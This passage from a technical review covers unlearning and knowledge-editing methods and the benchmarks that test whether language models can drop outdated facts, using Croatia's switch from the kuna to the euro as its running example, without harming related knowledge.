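One remedy is to block the part of an update that would harm other facts. MUDMAN, the method in the progress report, changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient has the same sign there as the gradient from a retain set. Sondej and Yang found that filtering weights one by one leaves too much damage. Each update is a column times a row, so damage runs along whole rows and columns of the matrix, and the retain examples never match the pattern of damage exactly. They used the fact about Italy's capital to identify the harmful parts of the update for Paris, then compared the remaining damage to the fact about Spain's capital with the effect on a rewording, "France's capital is Paris". Filtering individual weights left damage equal to 33 percent of the intended effect,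 and removing entire rows and columns cut this to 5 percent.

RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in June 2026, filters directions instead of rows and columns. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set so that the model fully expresses the unwanted knowledge. With the adapter in place, it makes one pass through the forget set and sums the gradients for each feed-forward matrix. Singular value decomposition then sorts the directions in the summed gradient by strength. RepSelect multiplies the component along each of the 512 strongest directions by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is that direction's strength and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. This nearly removes the strongest directions and keeps the weaker ones. RepSelect filters both keys and gradients this way, applies the result as a single update, and discards the adapter.

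The strongest directions in the forget set seem to be mostly shared with other text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions in the activations for a set of biological hazards accounted for 36 percent of the variation in ordinary biology text. They corresponded to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and even "the". Weaker directions responded to details such as the name of one viral strain. Four existing unlearning methods made much of their change in the shared directions. Later fine-tuning also makes much of its change there, so an attacker could easily reverse the unlearning. Sondej and Yang had already seen a related pattern in 50 runs with their earlier method, where fine-tuning reversed only the unlearning that took place after general performance had begun to suffer.

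Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five forget sets: biological hazards, cyber hazards, facts about famous people, animal abuse and sycophancy. They stopped each method once the model had changed by the same small amount on unrelated Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned the model on held-out material from the same category to bring the knowledge back. After this fine-tuning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answer was still 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best existing method. On biological hazards, RepSelect cut Llama's probability of the unwanted answer from 0.160 to 0.017, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.033. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original.

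The variant that Sondej and colleagues now recommend finds the strong directions in the retain set and divides by the squares of their strengths. This approximates dividing by how much ordinary text varies along each direction, which is close to what ROME does with C⁻¹, so it has the same limit. RepSelect can separate Paris from Madrid because something in the activations is specific to France, but whatever is specific to Croatia's currency applies equally to the question about 2015 and the one about today. None of the five forget sets contained facts that were still correct for an earlier date, and a model that had entirely lost the history of the kuna would get an excellent forgetting score.

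### Updates that contradict and updates that add

If the trouble came only from overlapping keys, adding a fact about a new subject should do about as much damage as changing an old one. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues compared the two (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025). They trained versions of GPT-2, and to a lesser extent the larger GPT-J, on 2,000 facts from CounterFact, which pairs simple true statements with false alternatives. In the additive case, they then taught each model 1,000 facts about invented subjects, such as the mother tongue of Sylvan Myrthil. In the contradictory case, they taught it 1,000 new facts and then 1,000 statements contradicting those. The later training targeted none of the original 2,000 facts, and in both cases they checked how many of those the model still got right.

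After additive training, the smallest GPT-2 still got about 93 percent of the original facts right, and 98 percent when Clemente and colleagues let training change only neurons that earlier training had used little. Contradictory training destroyed much of the original knowledge regardless of which neurons they let it change. Using 10 or 100 contradictions instead of 1,000 did less damage, but they report that accuracy on the unrelated facts still fell below 60 percent. The larger models showed the same contrast between additive and contradictory training.

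The memory picture explains a little of this, because a contradictory write has to cancel the old value as well as add the new one. In the two-number example, changing the kuna to the euro adds a vector of length 1.4, compared with 1 for writing the euro where nothing was stored. That difference is far too small to explain a collapse. Overlap in wording doesn't explain it either, because the invented facts followed the same sentence patterns as the real ones and did little harm. Longer training may have contributed, since full fine-tuning needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictions as to learn the invented facts. But LoRA training, with identical settings for both, damaged the old facts in the same way while learning the contradictions less well.

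The experiment is a harsh test because its contradictions were false, undated and unexplained, whereas news reports of a real change give its date and usually mention the old answer. The experiment also used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and it is unknown how far the result applies to current models. Clemente and colleagues' conclusion favours the date specification. People who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet remembered the old classification and when it changed, and the researchers suggest that models should also store conflicting facts with their context instead of overwriting them. They didn't build a method for this, but they showed that a simple classifier could use a model's activations and gradients to tell whether a statement was familiar, new or contradictory. The classifier was right 95 percent of the time on an ordinary pretrained model, so a developer could at least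 identify contradictory statements before training on them.

Facts that change over time may also be harder to update. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) found that models assigned lower probability to the answers they were supposed to adopt when questions were about changing facts than when they were about fixed ones. The paper takes this to mean that the parameters must change more. Kim and colleagues point to a different obstacle, small gradients.

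### Readable neurons and the limits of precision

If each neuron handled a single concept, an editor could perhaps change only the neurons responsible for an outdated answer. For years, most researchers thought this was impossible. According to the theory of superposition, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts.

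In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these cases have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

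Other work supports parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the tools researchers had trained to replace them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

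Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly clean concepts would pass through a shared space with fewer dimensions than there are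 concepts, so the weights would still link some unrelated concepts.

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, old and current facts can still be hard to separate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. For the kuna, these might include neurons for Croatia, for currencies and for the word "kuna" itself. Each has a clear job, but the model needs all of them to answer the question about 2015. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its job is easy to state, but suppressing it to change one of those answers would weaken the other.

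Since v = Wk, past and present questions that produce the same k also produce the same v, even if the neurons are easy to interpret. To separate the answers in W, an editor needs neurons that fire differently for past and present questions at a token where the model has already processed the date.

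## Building tests that tell targeted forgetting from general damage

When a model stops giving an outdated answer, it may have lost only that fact, or much other knowledge too. Repeating the original question doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model that produces nonsense about everything Croatian will also stop naming the kuna as Croatia's currency. A useful test set therefore includes both questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same.

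### Starting from what the original model knows

Testing begins with the unmodified model, because no method can remove an answer that the model never gave. Hossain and colleagues found that the newer answer was often already more probable. A developer should ask the original model each undated question several times and keep only the facts for which it usually gives the old answer.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, apply a filter of this kind. They turn each fact into a question with the options Yes, No and Unknown, and compute the entropy of the model's reply, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is 0 when all the probability falls on one option and 1 when it splits evenly between two. They count the model as knowing a fact if it picks Yes and H is at most 1.

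Skipping this check can also harm the model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compared three ways of compiling a forget set and found that damage to retained knowledge rose with the share of facts in the set that the model had not known. The check matters equally for questions about facts the model should retain, because a question about Hungary's currency can't reveal forgetting if the model never knew the answer.

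### The questions to ask

For Croatia's currency, a small test set might look like this.

| Kind of question | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is the currency of Croatia? | Euro |
| Reworded | What money do people use in Croatia? | Euro |
| Indirect | What do shops take in the country whose capital is Zagreb? | Euro |
| Consequence | Does a visitor from Vienna need to change money in Zagreb? | No |
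| Neighbour: same subject | What is the capital of Croatia? | Zagreb |
| Neighbour: same relation | What is the currency of Hungary? | Forint |
| Neighbour: same old answer | Which animal gave the kuna its name? | Marten |
| Neighbour: same word | In which country do most of the Kuna people live? | Panama |
| Unrelated | In what year did Julius Caesar die? | 44 BC |

The reworded and indirect questions detect under-forgetting, where the model has only learned to avoid one sentence. The question about the Kuna people detects whether the model reacts to the word "kuna" regardless of its meaning. Questions about the kuna that specify a date should also be included among the neighbours, but scored separately.

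Privacy tests often include a reverse question, which gives the answer and asks for the subject. Reverse questions need care when the fact is outdated rather than private. A model should still answer "Croatia" when asked "Which country used the kuna until the end of 2022?", but a test designed for private information would count that reply as a leak.

### Reliability, generality and specificity

Editing researchers summarize the replies in three scores, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, define as conditions on the edited model. Let f be the original model, f′ the changed one, and f(q) the answer that f gives to question q. E contains the direct questions, G the other questions whose answers should change, and L the questions whose answers should not. The right answer after the change is o(q), and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaged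 over questions, the conditions become

reliability = (1/|E|) Σ 1[f′(q) = o(q)], over q in E,

generality = (1/|G|) Σ 1[f′(q) = o(q)], over q in G,

specificity = (1/|L|) Σ 1[f′(q) = f(q)], over q in L.

Unlearning researchers usually measure the share of questions that still get the old answer instead of reliability, the share that get the new one. A developer dealing with an outdated fact needs both figures. If the share of replies naming the kuna as Croatia's currency falls from 90 to 5 percent, the other 95 percent might name the euro, refuse to answer or be gibberish.

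Specificity has the same weakness as Ni and colleagues' rule, because a model scores higher if it keeps its mistakes. Restricting L to questions that the original model answered correctly avoids this, and the score then measures the share of correct knowledge that the model kept.

### Comparing the target with matched neighbours

Suppose a developer tries two methods on the same model and gets these invented results.

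| Invented figures | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions that get the old answer | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Neighbouring questions answered correctly | 90% | 86% | 25% |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 70% | 69% | 67% |

On the first and last rows, the models look almost equally good. The neighbours separate them. If T is the score on the target, N the score on the neighbours, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark before and after, the part of the fall that the neighbours don't share is

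(T₀ − T₁) − (N₀ − N₁).

For model A this is 85 − 4 = 81 points, and for model B it is 85 − 65 = 20 points. If the target had suffered only the same damage as the facts around it, model B would still have lost 65 of its 85 points. Economists use the same calculation, called difference in differences, to separate the effect of a policy from a trend that also affected places without it.

The subtraction works only if the neighbours start from about the same score as the target questions, because neighbours that start at 40 percent can't fall by 65 points. The two groups should also have the same form and length, and the developer should score them by the same rule. A low result doesn't prove that the method missed the target, because it may have removed the target facts and the neighbouring facts together, but users still lose the neighbouring facts.

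Several recent results support choosing neighbours close to the target. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured how much worse models predicted text at three distances from the forget set. For every combination of model and unlearning algorithm, the damage was greatest at the nearest distance and least at the farthest. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern with distance measured between the model's internal representations. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives the pattern for gradient ascent in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. It counts damage as collateral only if retraining without the forget set would have avoided it.

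General tests can miss this damage. In *RA²* (2026), a model that had unlearned hazardous biology scored 57.5 on a general benchmark. Its score fell to 46.5 in one version and 24.6 in another when the same harmless questions also contained material close to the forgotten subject.

*PreUnlearn* suggests a second control. It ran unlearning on 100 different forget sets and tested each resulting model on the other 99 sets. A developer could use the same settings to make a copy of the model forget something unrelated, then check whether that copy also produces "kuna" less often. If it does, part of the apparent forgetting comes from the unlearning procedure itself.

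### How SUITE draws the boundary

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed test of this kind in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They argue that the two halves of an unlearning test are unequal, because the model must fail to recall a few facts however it is asked about them, but retain everything else it knows. Nobody can list everything else, so in practice the choice of examples to keep determines what the model forgets.

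Their test, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has a direct, a reverse and an indirect question. One fact is that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The direct question names the shuttle and asks for the time, the reverse question gives the time and asks for the shuttle, and the indirect question mentions only a disaster in January 1986. Every question has 15 further wordings, and different language models wrote the wordings for training and for testing. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model answers none of its questions correctly, in any wording.

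Sixteen tiers of questions, ordered by closeness to the topic, lie on the other side of the boundary. Tier 0 covers facts about the space shuttle Challenger other than the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, other accidents and other space missions. Training never includes the last five tiers. SUITE also has questions with the same form as the forget questions (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres), questions that share a word with them (the depth of Challenger Deep), and general-knowledge questions.

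Earlier benchmarks lacked much of this. According to Peleg and colleagues, LKF, a set of lesser-known historical facts, tested forgetting only with reworded training questions, and retention with reworded versions of questions the model had practised. Other benchmarks didn't control how close the retained facts were to the forgotten ones. To measure the effect, Peleg and colleagues built an imitation of LKF from their own Challenger questions, used it to make a small Llama model unlearn the topic, and scored the result both ways.

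The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed. The first two columns of figures are for training on the imitation of LKF, and the last is for training on SUITE.

| Method | LKF-style training, direct questions | LKF-style training, all questions | SUITE training, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
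| PDU | 12 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on the forget set, looks nearly perfect on direct questions but fails completely on the full set. After the LKF-style training, the model had apparently learned to react to a string of characters. It produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger", including one about the Dodge car, but gave plausible answers when the word began with a lowercase letter.

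The older way of testing retention was just as misleading. NPO (negative preference optimization) makes the old answers less probable than they were in the original model, and Peleg and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on the retain set. On the LKF-style test, the combined method raised the score for retained facts from 27.7 to 76.5 percent, because training had included those questions. On new questions from the same tiers, the score fell from 36.0 to 20.8 percent.

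No method protected tier 0 when the training examples left it out. The original model answered 44 percent of the tier 0 questions correctly, and none of the unlearned models answered more than 16 percent correctly. The model unlearned with JensUn++ answered none correctly and refused even to give the year of Challenger's first flight.

### What JensUn++ adds

JensUn++ is the method that Peleg and colleagues developed alongside the test. It trains the model to answer forget questions with a set refusal, for Llama "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the original model. The combined loss is

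L = λ_f α L_f + λ_r L_r, with α = ‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + ε),

where L_f and L_r are the forget and retain losses, λ_f and λ_r are fixed weights, g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two losses at the model's output, and ε is a tiny constant. The factor α shrinks the forget term when its gradient is much the larger, as it is early in training, and enlarges it later.

In half of the forget examples, JensUn++ trains the model to refuse at once. In the rest, the model sees the first few words of the true answer and must refuse from there. Without this second kind of example, the model still revealed 48 percent of the Challenger facts when asked in all the different ways, even though its training loss had fallen almost to zero. JensUn++ also pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same form, so that the model can't use the form alone to decide when to refuse.

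Peleg and colleagues then made each model forget all four topics, one after another. In Llama, JensUn++ cut the share of facts revealed from 95 to 3 percent, while accuracy on all retained questions fell from 53.2 to 51.6 percent. With the older JensUn, the next best method at forgetting, the model still revealed 14 percent of the facts and answered 77 percent of the forget questions with gibberish, which never happened with JensUn++. Role-play, questions in French and Spanish, and other tricks drew no further facts from the Llama model trained with JensUn++.

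The same experiment includes a real counterpart to model B, a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. GradDiff reduced the share of facts revealed from 88 to 6 percent, and the model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.6. But its accuracy on tier 0 fell from 38.7 to 12.0 percent. JensUn++ did better on that tier, at 29.3 percent, but this was still about a quarter below the original model's accuracy.

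Subtracting one of these falls from the other doesn't give an exact result, because SUITE scores a forgotten fact by its most revealing question and retained facts by their average. Some groups are also small. In the Challenger experiment, the tier-0 scores fit a set of 25 questions, so the fall from 44 to 36 percent with JensUn++ amounts to two answers. Peleg and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the Challenger topic, which makes the scores for that topic somewhat flattering. The results for all four topics are better evidence, although the largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

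SUITE would need changes before it could test whether a model has correctly forgotten an outdated fact, because it treats the entire history of a topic as material to forget and counts a refusal as success. For Croatia's currency, the history of the kuna would have to become retained material, in a tier even closer than tier 0, and "euro" would have to be the only correct answer to the direct question. Separate recovery tests would be needed to check whether a fact the model refuses to state remains in its weights.

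### Facts from which a model can infer the old answer

Indirect questions test a few of the ways a model could recover a forgotten fact. Wei and colleagues search for such ways systematically. In their example, a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, from which it could infer the forgotten fact.

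They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a public database derived largely from Wikipedia. For each fact, they collected related statements that the model still accepted with confidence and that linked the subject to the object in at most three steps. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these statements implied the forgotten fact. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 test cases. The final score is

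UES = average of [J(S) − J(S′)] / J(S),

where S and S′ are the sets of supporting statements before and after unlearning and J is the rating. A score of 1 means that nobody could infer the fact any longer, and 0 means that unlearning made no difference.

In most settings, the score was at least 20 percent lower than when Wei and colleagues considered only the model's belief in the fact, and in more than half it was over 30 percent lower. One model became unsure whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, so the judge could infer the fact from those two links.

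The study also checked about 2,000 neighbouring facts that played no part in these inferences. After gradient ascent on questions changed all the weights of Llama 3 8B, the direct score was a respectable 0.80 and the MMLU score stayed at 63.3 percent, but the model gave the same reply as before to only 26 percent of the neighbouring questions. Wei and colleagues think training against the reply "Yes" changed how the model answered such questions in general. Training on plain sentences did less damage but also produced less forgetting.

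For outdated facts, the inference test must specify a date. A judge who reads that Croatia's central bank issued kuna banknotes until 2022 can rightly conclude that Croatians once paid in kuna. The judge should rate only whether the remaining statements imply that they still do. Without that restriction, a model scores better for forgetting true facts about the past. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* uses a version of the same score and treats a chain of inference as broken once the model loses any one fact in it, even a true statement about the past.

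### Consequences of an edit

Wei and colleagues look for facts that lead back to the old answer, while UniEdit examines what follows from the new one. Chen and colleagues intend UniEdit for revising incorrect or outdated knowledge. It contains about 311,000 cases from 25 fields, built from Wikidata. For each edited triple, a program collects a short chain of connected triples and turns it into a question. The question tests generality if the chain contains the whole edited triple, and specificity if it contains only part of the triple or none of it.

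One edit, for instance, adds the fact that a meteorite called Alkali was found in Nevada. The generality question asks for the lowest temperature recorded in the place where Alkali was found, so the model must combine the new fact with one it may already have learned. Other questions use an alias, reverse the relation, or ask whether two descriptions refer to the same thing.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, show how much the choice of test matters.

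| Method | Reliability | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

The top row shows that the unedited model already answered 52 percent of the generality questions correctly, so the nearly identical scores of ROME and GRACE mean that their edits carried over to almost none of these questions. GRACE stores a correction and applies it only when the model's internal state closely resembles the one at the edit, which explains its perfect specificity. SERAC sends related questions to a second model trained for the purpose. It generalizes far better, but it also changes about one in six answers that should have stayed the same.

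More complicated questions were harder when they tested generality. When they tested specificity, extra steps made no difference or raised scores, and Chen and colleagues think this is because a longer question has less in common with the edit. Questions that shared both the relation and the object with the edit were harder than those that shared only the object. Short neighbouring questions that are close to the target are therefore better tests, since elaborate ones make a damaged model look better than it is.

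After an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump, UniEdit's rule would correctly classify the president's party as a fact that should change too. But (United States, vice president, Harris) shares only its subject with the edit, so the rule would count "Harris" as correctly preserved knowledge, even though it is also outdated. Someone who knows what else changed at the same time needs to check any test set built for outdated facts.

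### Using a forgotten fact from an old document

Suppose an accountant gives a model a 2015 hotel bill from Zagreb and asks which currency the guest paid in. The bill is in kuna, so the model should read that from the page and answer "kuna", even if it has unlearned the kuna as Croatia's current currency.

The formal definition of unlearning in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. If a prompt doesn't contain a forgotten triple, the prompt and reply together must not contain it. If the prompt does contain it, as the hotel bill does, the model may repeat it.

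*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* tested whether models can still use forgotten information when a passage supplies it. The researchers used TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, and applied six methods to make two models forget 5 percent of those authors. They then asked each question twice, once alone and once with a passage containing the answer. A good result is a low score without the passage and a high score with it. A language model judged the replies and agreed with a human reader on 117 of 120 replies.

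On Google's Gemma 2B, every method lowered the model's score when it was given a passage containing the answer, by 15.5 to 100 percent. RMU had the best results on the usual tests, with no correct answers from memory and little loss elsewhere. But when given the passage, the RMU model still got no answers right and produced strings of repeated syllables. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the RMU model answered 5 percent correctly with the passage. NPO preserved more of the ability to answer from the passage, with 81 percent on Gemma and 84 percent on Qwen.

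The researchers attribute the failure to the forgetting step, which makes certain words improbable or distorts the model's representation of them wherever they occur, including in a document. To fix this, they add a third term to the loss that penalizes the model for departing from the original model's reply when it is given a forgotten fact together with its passage. With this term, RMU's score with the passage rose to 99 percent on Gemma and 97 percent on Qwen, while answers from memory stayed at only 1 percent. NPO's score also rose, but its forgetting weakened slightly, with answers from memory rising from 19 to 25 percent on Gemma.

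In these tests, the passages usually stated the answer outright. When the researchers put it in longer, noisier text, the repaired RMU on Gemma scored only about 60 percent, compared with 1 percent for the original version. Old contracts and reports are more like the noisy text. None of the invented authors had facts that changed over time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can distinguish what a document says was true when it was written from what is true now.

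A test for outdated facts can check this with two questions about each document. For the hotel bill, the questions are what the guest paid with and what a guest would pay with today. A model could score well on the first question just by copying whatever it reads, as many did in *When Benchmarks Age*. It has used the old document correctly only if it answers "kuna" to the first question and "euro" to the second.

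## Relying on further training or on retrieved documents

A developer might skip targeted methods and rely on continued pretraining to replace old answers such as the kuna, or on a search system to supply a current page with each question.

### Separate tests for unchanged, updated and new facts

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, took T5, a Google model with 737 million parameters, and trained it further on about 222,000 recent news articles. They wrote fill-in-the-blank sentences to test three groups of facts: facts the news could not have changed, such as Dante's birthplace; facts it had changed; and new facts. A fact tied to a fixed date, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010, counts as unchanged. To that extent the benchmark is consistent with the date specification, because the model must retain facts about the past to do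 well.

To compare methods, Jang and colleagues divide what a model forgets by what it gains. For a single update, their ratio is

FUAR = max(0, I₀ − I₁) / [max(0, U₁ − U₀) + max(0, N₁ − N₀)],

where I, U and N are the scores on unchanged, updated and new facts, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark before and after. Lower is better, and 0 means that the model forgot nothing. Ordinary continued pretraining cut the score on unchanged facts from 24.17 to 12.89 percent. It raised the score on updated facts from 1.62 to 10.17 percent and the score on new facts by about 1.9 points, so

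FUAR = 11.28 / (8.55 + 1.89) = 1.08.

The best method froze the model's original encoder, the part that reads the input, and trained the rest of the model together with a small second encoder. This brought the ratio down to 0.28.

FUAR compares percentages of very different totals, since the test has 17,474 unchanged facts but only 924 updated and 797 new ones. A value of 1 therefore doesn't mean that one unchanged fact was forgotten for each fact gained, though Jang and colleagues read it that way. Ordinary training lost about 1,970 facts and gained about 94. Developers can use FUAR to rank methods on the same test, but not to judge whether an update was worth making.

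Another limitation of FUAR is that its test of updated facts checks only whether the new answer appears, so a model that still gives the outdated answer scores the same as one that gives no answer.

### EvolvingQA and the first scores for old answers

Kim and colleagues filled this gap with EvolvingQA, a benchmark built from changes to Wikipedia between February and August 2023. They trained a T5 of the same size on the complete February version, then on six monthly sets of changed passages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a question with an outdated and an updated answer where an edit altered a fact. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for March.

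| Method | Outdated answer | Updated answer | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.30 | 2.41 | 5.17 |
| Full further training | 2.43 | 2.23 | 3.78 |
| LoRA | 2.64 | 2.64 | 4.65 |
| Retrieved passages | 4.23 | 23.87 | 40.58 |

After full training on the March changes, the model still gave the outdated answer slightly more often than the updated one. With retrieved passages, it gave the updated answer more than five times as often.

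The result for further training is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model gave the outdated answer to only 2.3 percent of the questions before any update and so had almost nothing to forget. A developer who first checked what the original model knew would have discarded nearly all of the 7,293 questions. The original model also gave the updated answer about as often as the outdated one, partly because some questions revealed their answers.

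Kim and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two answers, which doesn't require the model to produce either one. The outdated answer was more probable in 53.3 percent of cases before the March training and 52.2 percent after it. Further training barely changed this share, although a model that knew neither answer would also score about 50 percent.

Some of the edits were corrections rather than updates. In one example, the rank by area that Alaska would have if it were a country changes from 16th to 17th within a month. Alaska's area did not shrink, so the old rank was presumably a mistake, and a model should stop giving it even for earlier dates. Numbers and dates were the hardest answers to update, with scores near zero in every month.

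### Small gradients

To explain why the old answers persisted, Kim and colleagues examined the gradients, which determine how far a training step moves the weights. Passages with edited facts produced much smaller gradients, often close to zero, than passages with new facts. The researchers suggest that an edited passage looks so much like the one the model has already learned that training on it changes little.

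This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −log p, and the training step raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p. A model confident about the kuna gives "euro" a low p, so that word should produce a large update. But Kim and colleagues measured whole passages, in which the model had to fill in many names and dates. The edit had probably left most of these unchanged, and words the model already predicts well add almost nothing to the gradient. The signal about the changed fact may therefore have been strong but limited to a word or two.

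Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, isolated the changed word. They trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on invented biographies, in which people changed employers between 2000 and 2024. They then changed one fact at a time, computing the loss only on the new answer, until it became more probable than the old one. The number of training steps this took was roughly

N = D / (η A ‖g₀‖),

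where D is log P_old − log P_new at the start, η is the learning rate, g₀ is the initial gradient, and A is a constant that they fitted once for all their models. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual number of steps. A small gradient does slow an update, and so does confidence in the old answer. Overwriting a known fact took longer than adding one about a new person, for instance 73 steps against 52 in one of the smallest models.

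The order of the original training text also mattered. Models trained on each person's records in date order needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps than models trained on the same records shuffled, mainly because their initial gradients were larger. But they did well only on the period they had been trained on most recently. They had lost the history along with the outdated answers, and so came close to meeting the replace specification by accident.

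Zhao and Zhu avoided this loss by shuffling the older, dated records and keeping only the recent ones in order. After they briefly trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, on records arranged this way, its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42 to 98 percent. The records were selected and ordered for this purpose, so the result is stronger evidence about well-prepared data than about a fresh crawl of the web.

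### How old text keeps an old answer alive

A theory published in May 2026 explains why the mix of old and new text matters so much. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed a transformer with a single layer and simplified attention. In their account, training links each word to the answers that appear with it, and the strength of each link approaches a value set by how often the training text pairs the two. Reduced to a single number and without random fluctuations, the remaining distance e from that value after T steps is

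e(T) = (1 − ηh)ᵀ e(0),

where η is the learning rate and h is a positive number that depends on the text. Since 1 − ηh is less than 1, the starting point matters less with every step. If the new text contains none of the old facts, the model eventually loses them all, whether they are outdated or still true.

One common defence, regularization, adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their old values. According to the theory, this slows the forgetting but doesn't change how much the model eventually forgets. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a model with several layers, which forgot more slowly at first but eventually forgot just as completely.

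The alternative is replay, which mixes old text into the new. If new text makes up a share α of the mixture, the model moves towards

(1 − α) × old answers + α × new answers.

Mixing old text into further training helps preserve ordinary facts, as a developer wants, but it also helps preserve outdated ones. Suppose a fifth of the mixture is old text that gives the kuna as Croatia's currency without a date, and the rest gives the euro. In this simple theory, the kuna keeps about a fifth of the support. Jang and colleagues saw the same side effect in 2021. When they mixed original training text into the news, the model scored 6.49 percent on updated facts, compared with 10.17 percent without the old text.

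Developers often lack the original training text, so Wang and colleagues generate the replay text with the old model. Their method, STOC, selects the most informative snippets of the new text and has the old model continue them. In a small model trained on equal shares of new and replayed text, it preserved the first word of 56 percent of the old answers, against 21 percent for an earlier method. But if a snippet concerned Croatian money, the old model would presumably continue it with the old currency, the kuna. This problem couldn't appear in the controlled experiments because the old and new facts were about different people. Developers who update a model with replay should therefore filter superseded statements out of the replay text or add dates to them.

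### Larger models and ordinary web text

Recent experiments with larger models found little overall loss from training on new text alone, although the theory seems to predict a severe one. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages that Common Crawl had collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on questions about events after their cutoff, and five also improved on questions about earlier events. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within one point of the original.

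The web pages account for much of the difference. Only 30 to 40 percent of the addresses in these crawls were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. Training on new web text therefore includes some replay of older text, which can preserve outdated facts as well as true ones.

The averages also don't show that many correct answers became wrong after training. Öncel and colleagues counted the questions that each model got right only before or only after training. Across 191 combinations of model, settings and question set, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. OLMo2-7B, which learned the most, went from wrong to right on 25.3 percent of the true-or-false questions about recent events and from right to wrong on 13.1 percent. Some of these changes must be due to guessing, since a true-or-false question is easy to get right by chance. Gains and losses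 both rose with the learning rate, and no setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

These experiments don't show whether the models forgot outdated facts, because Öncel and colleagues divided the questions by date, not by whether a newer fact had replaced an older one. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides part of the needed test by separating changed from unchanged facts in Wikipedia from 2014 to 2024 and measuring how well a model predicts the names in each group.

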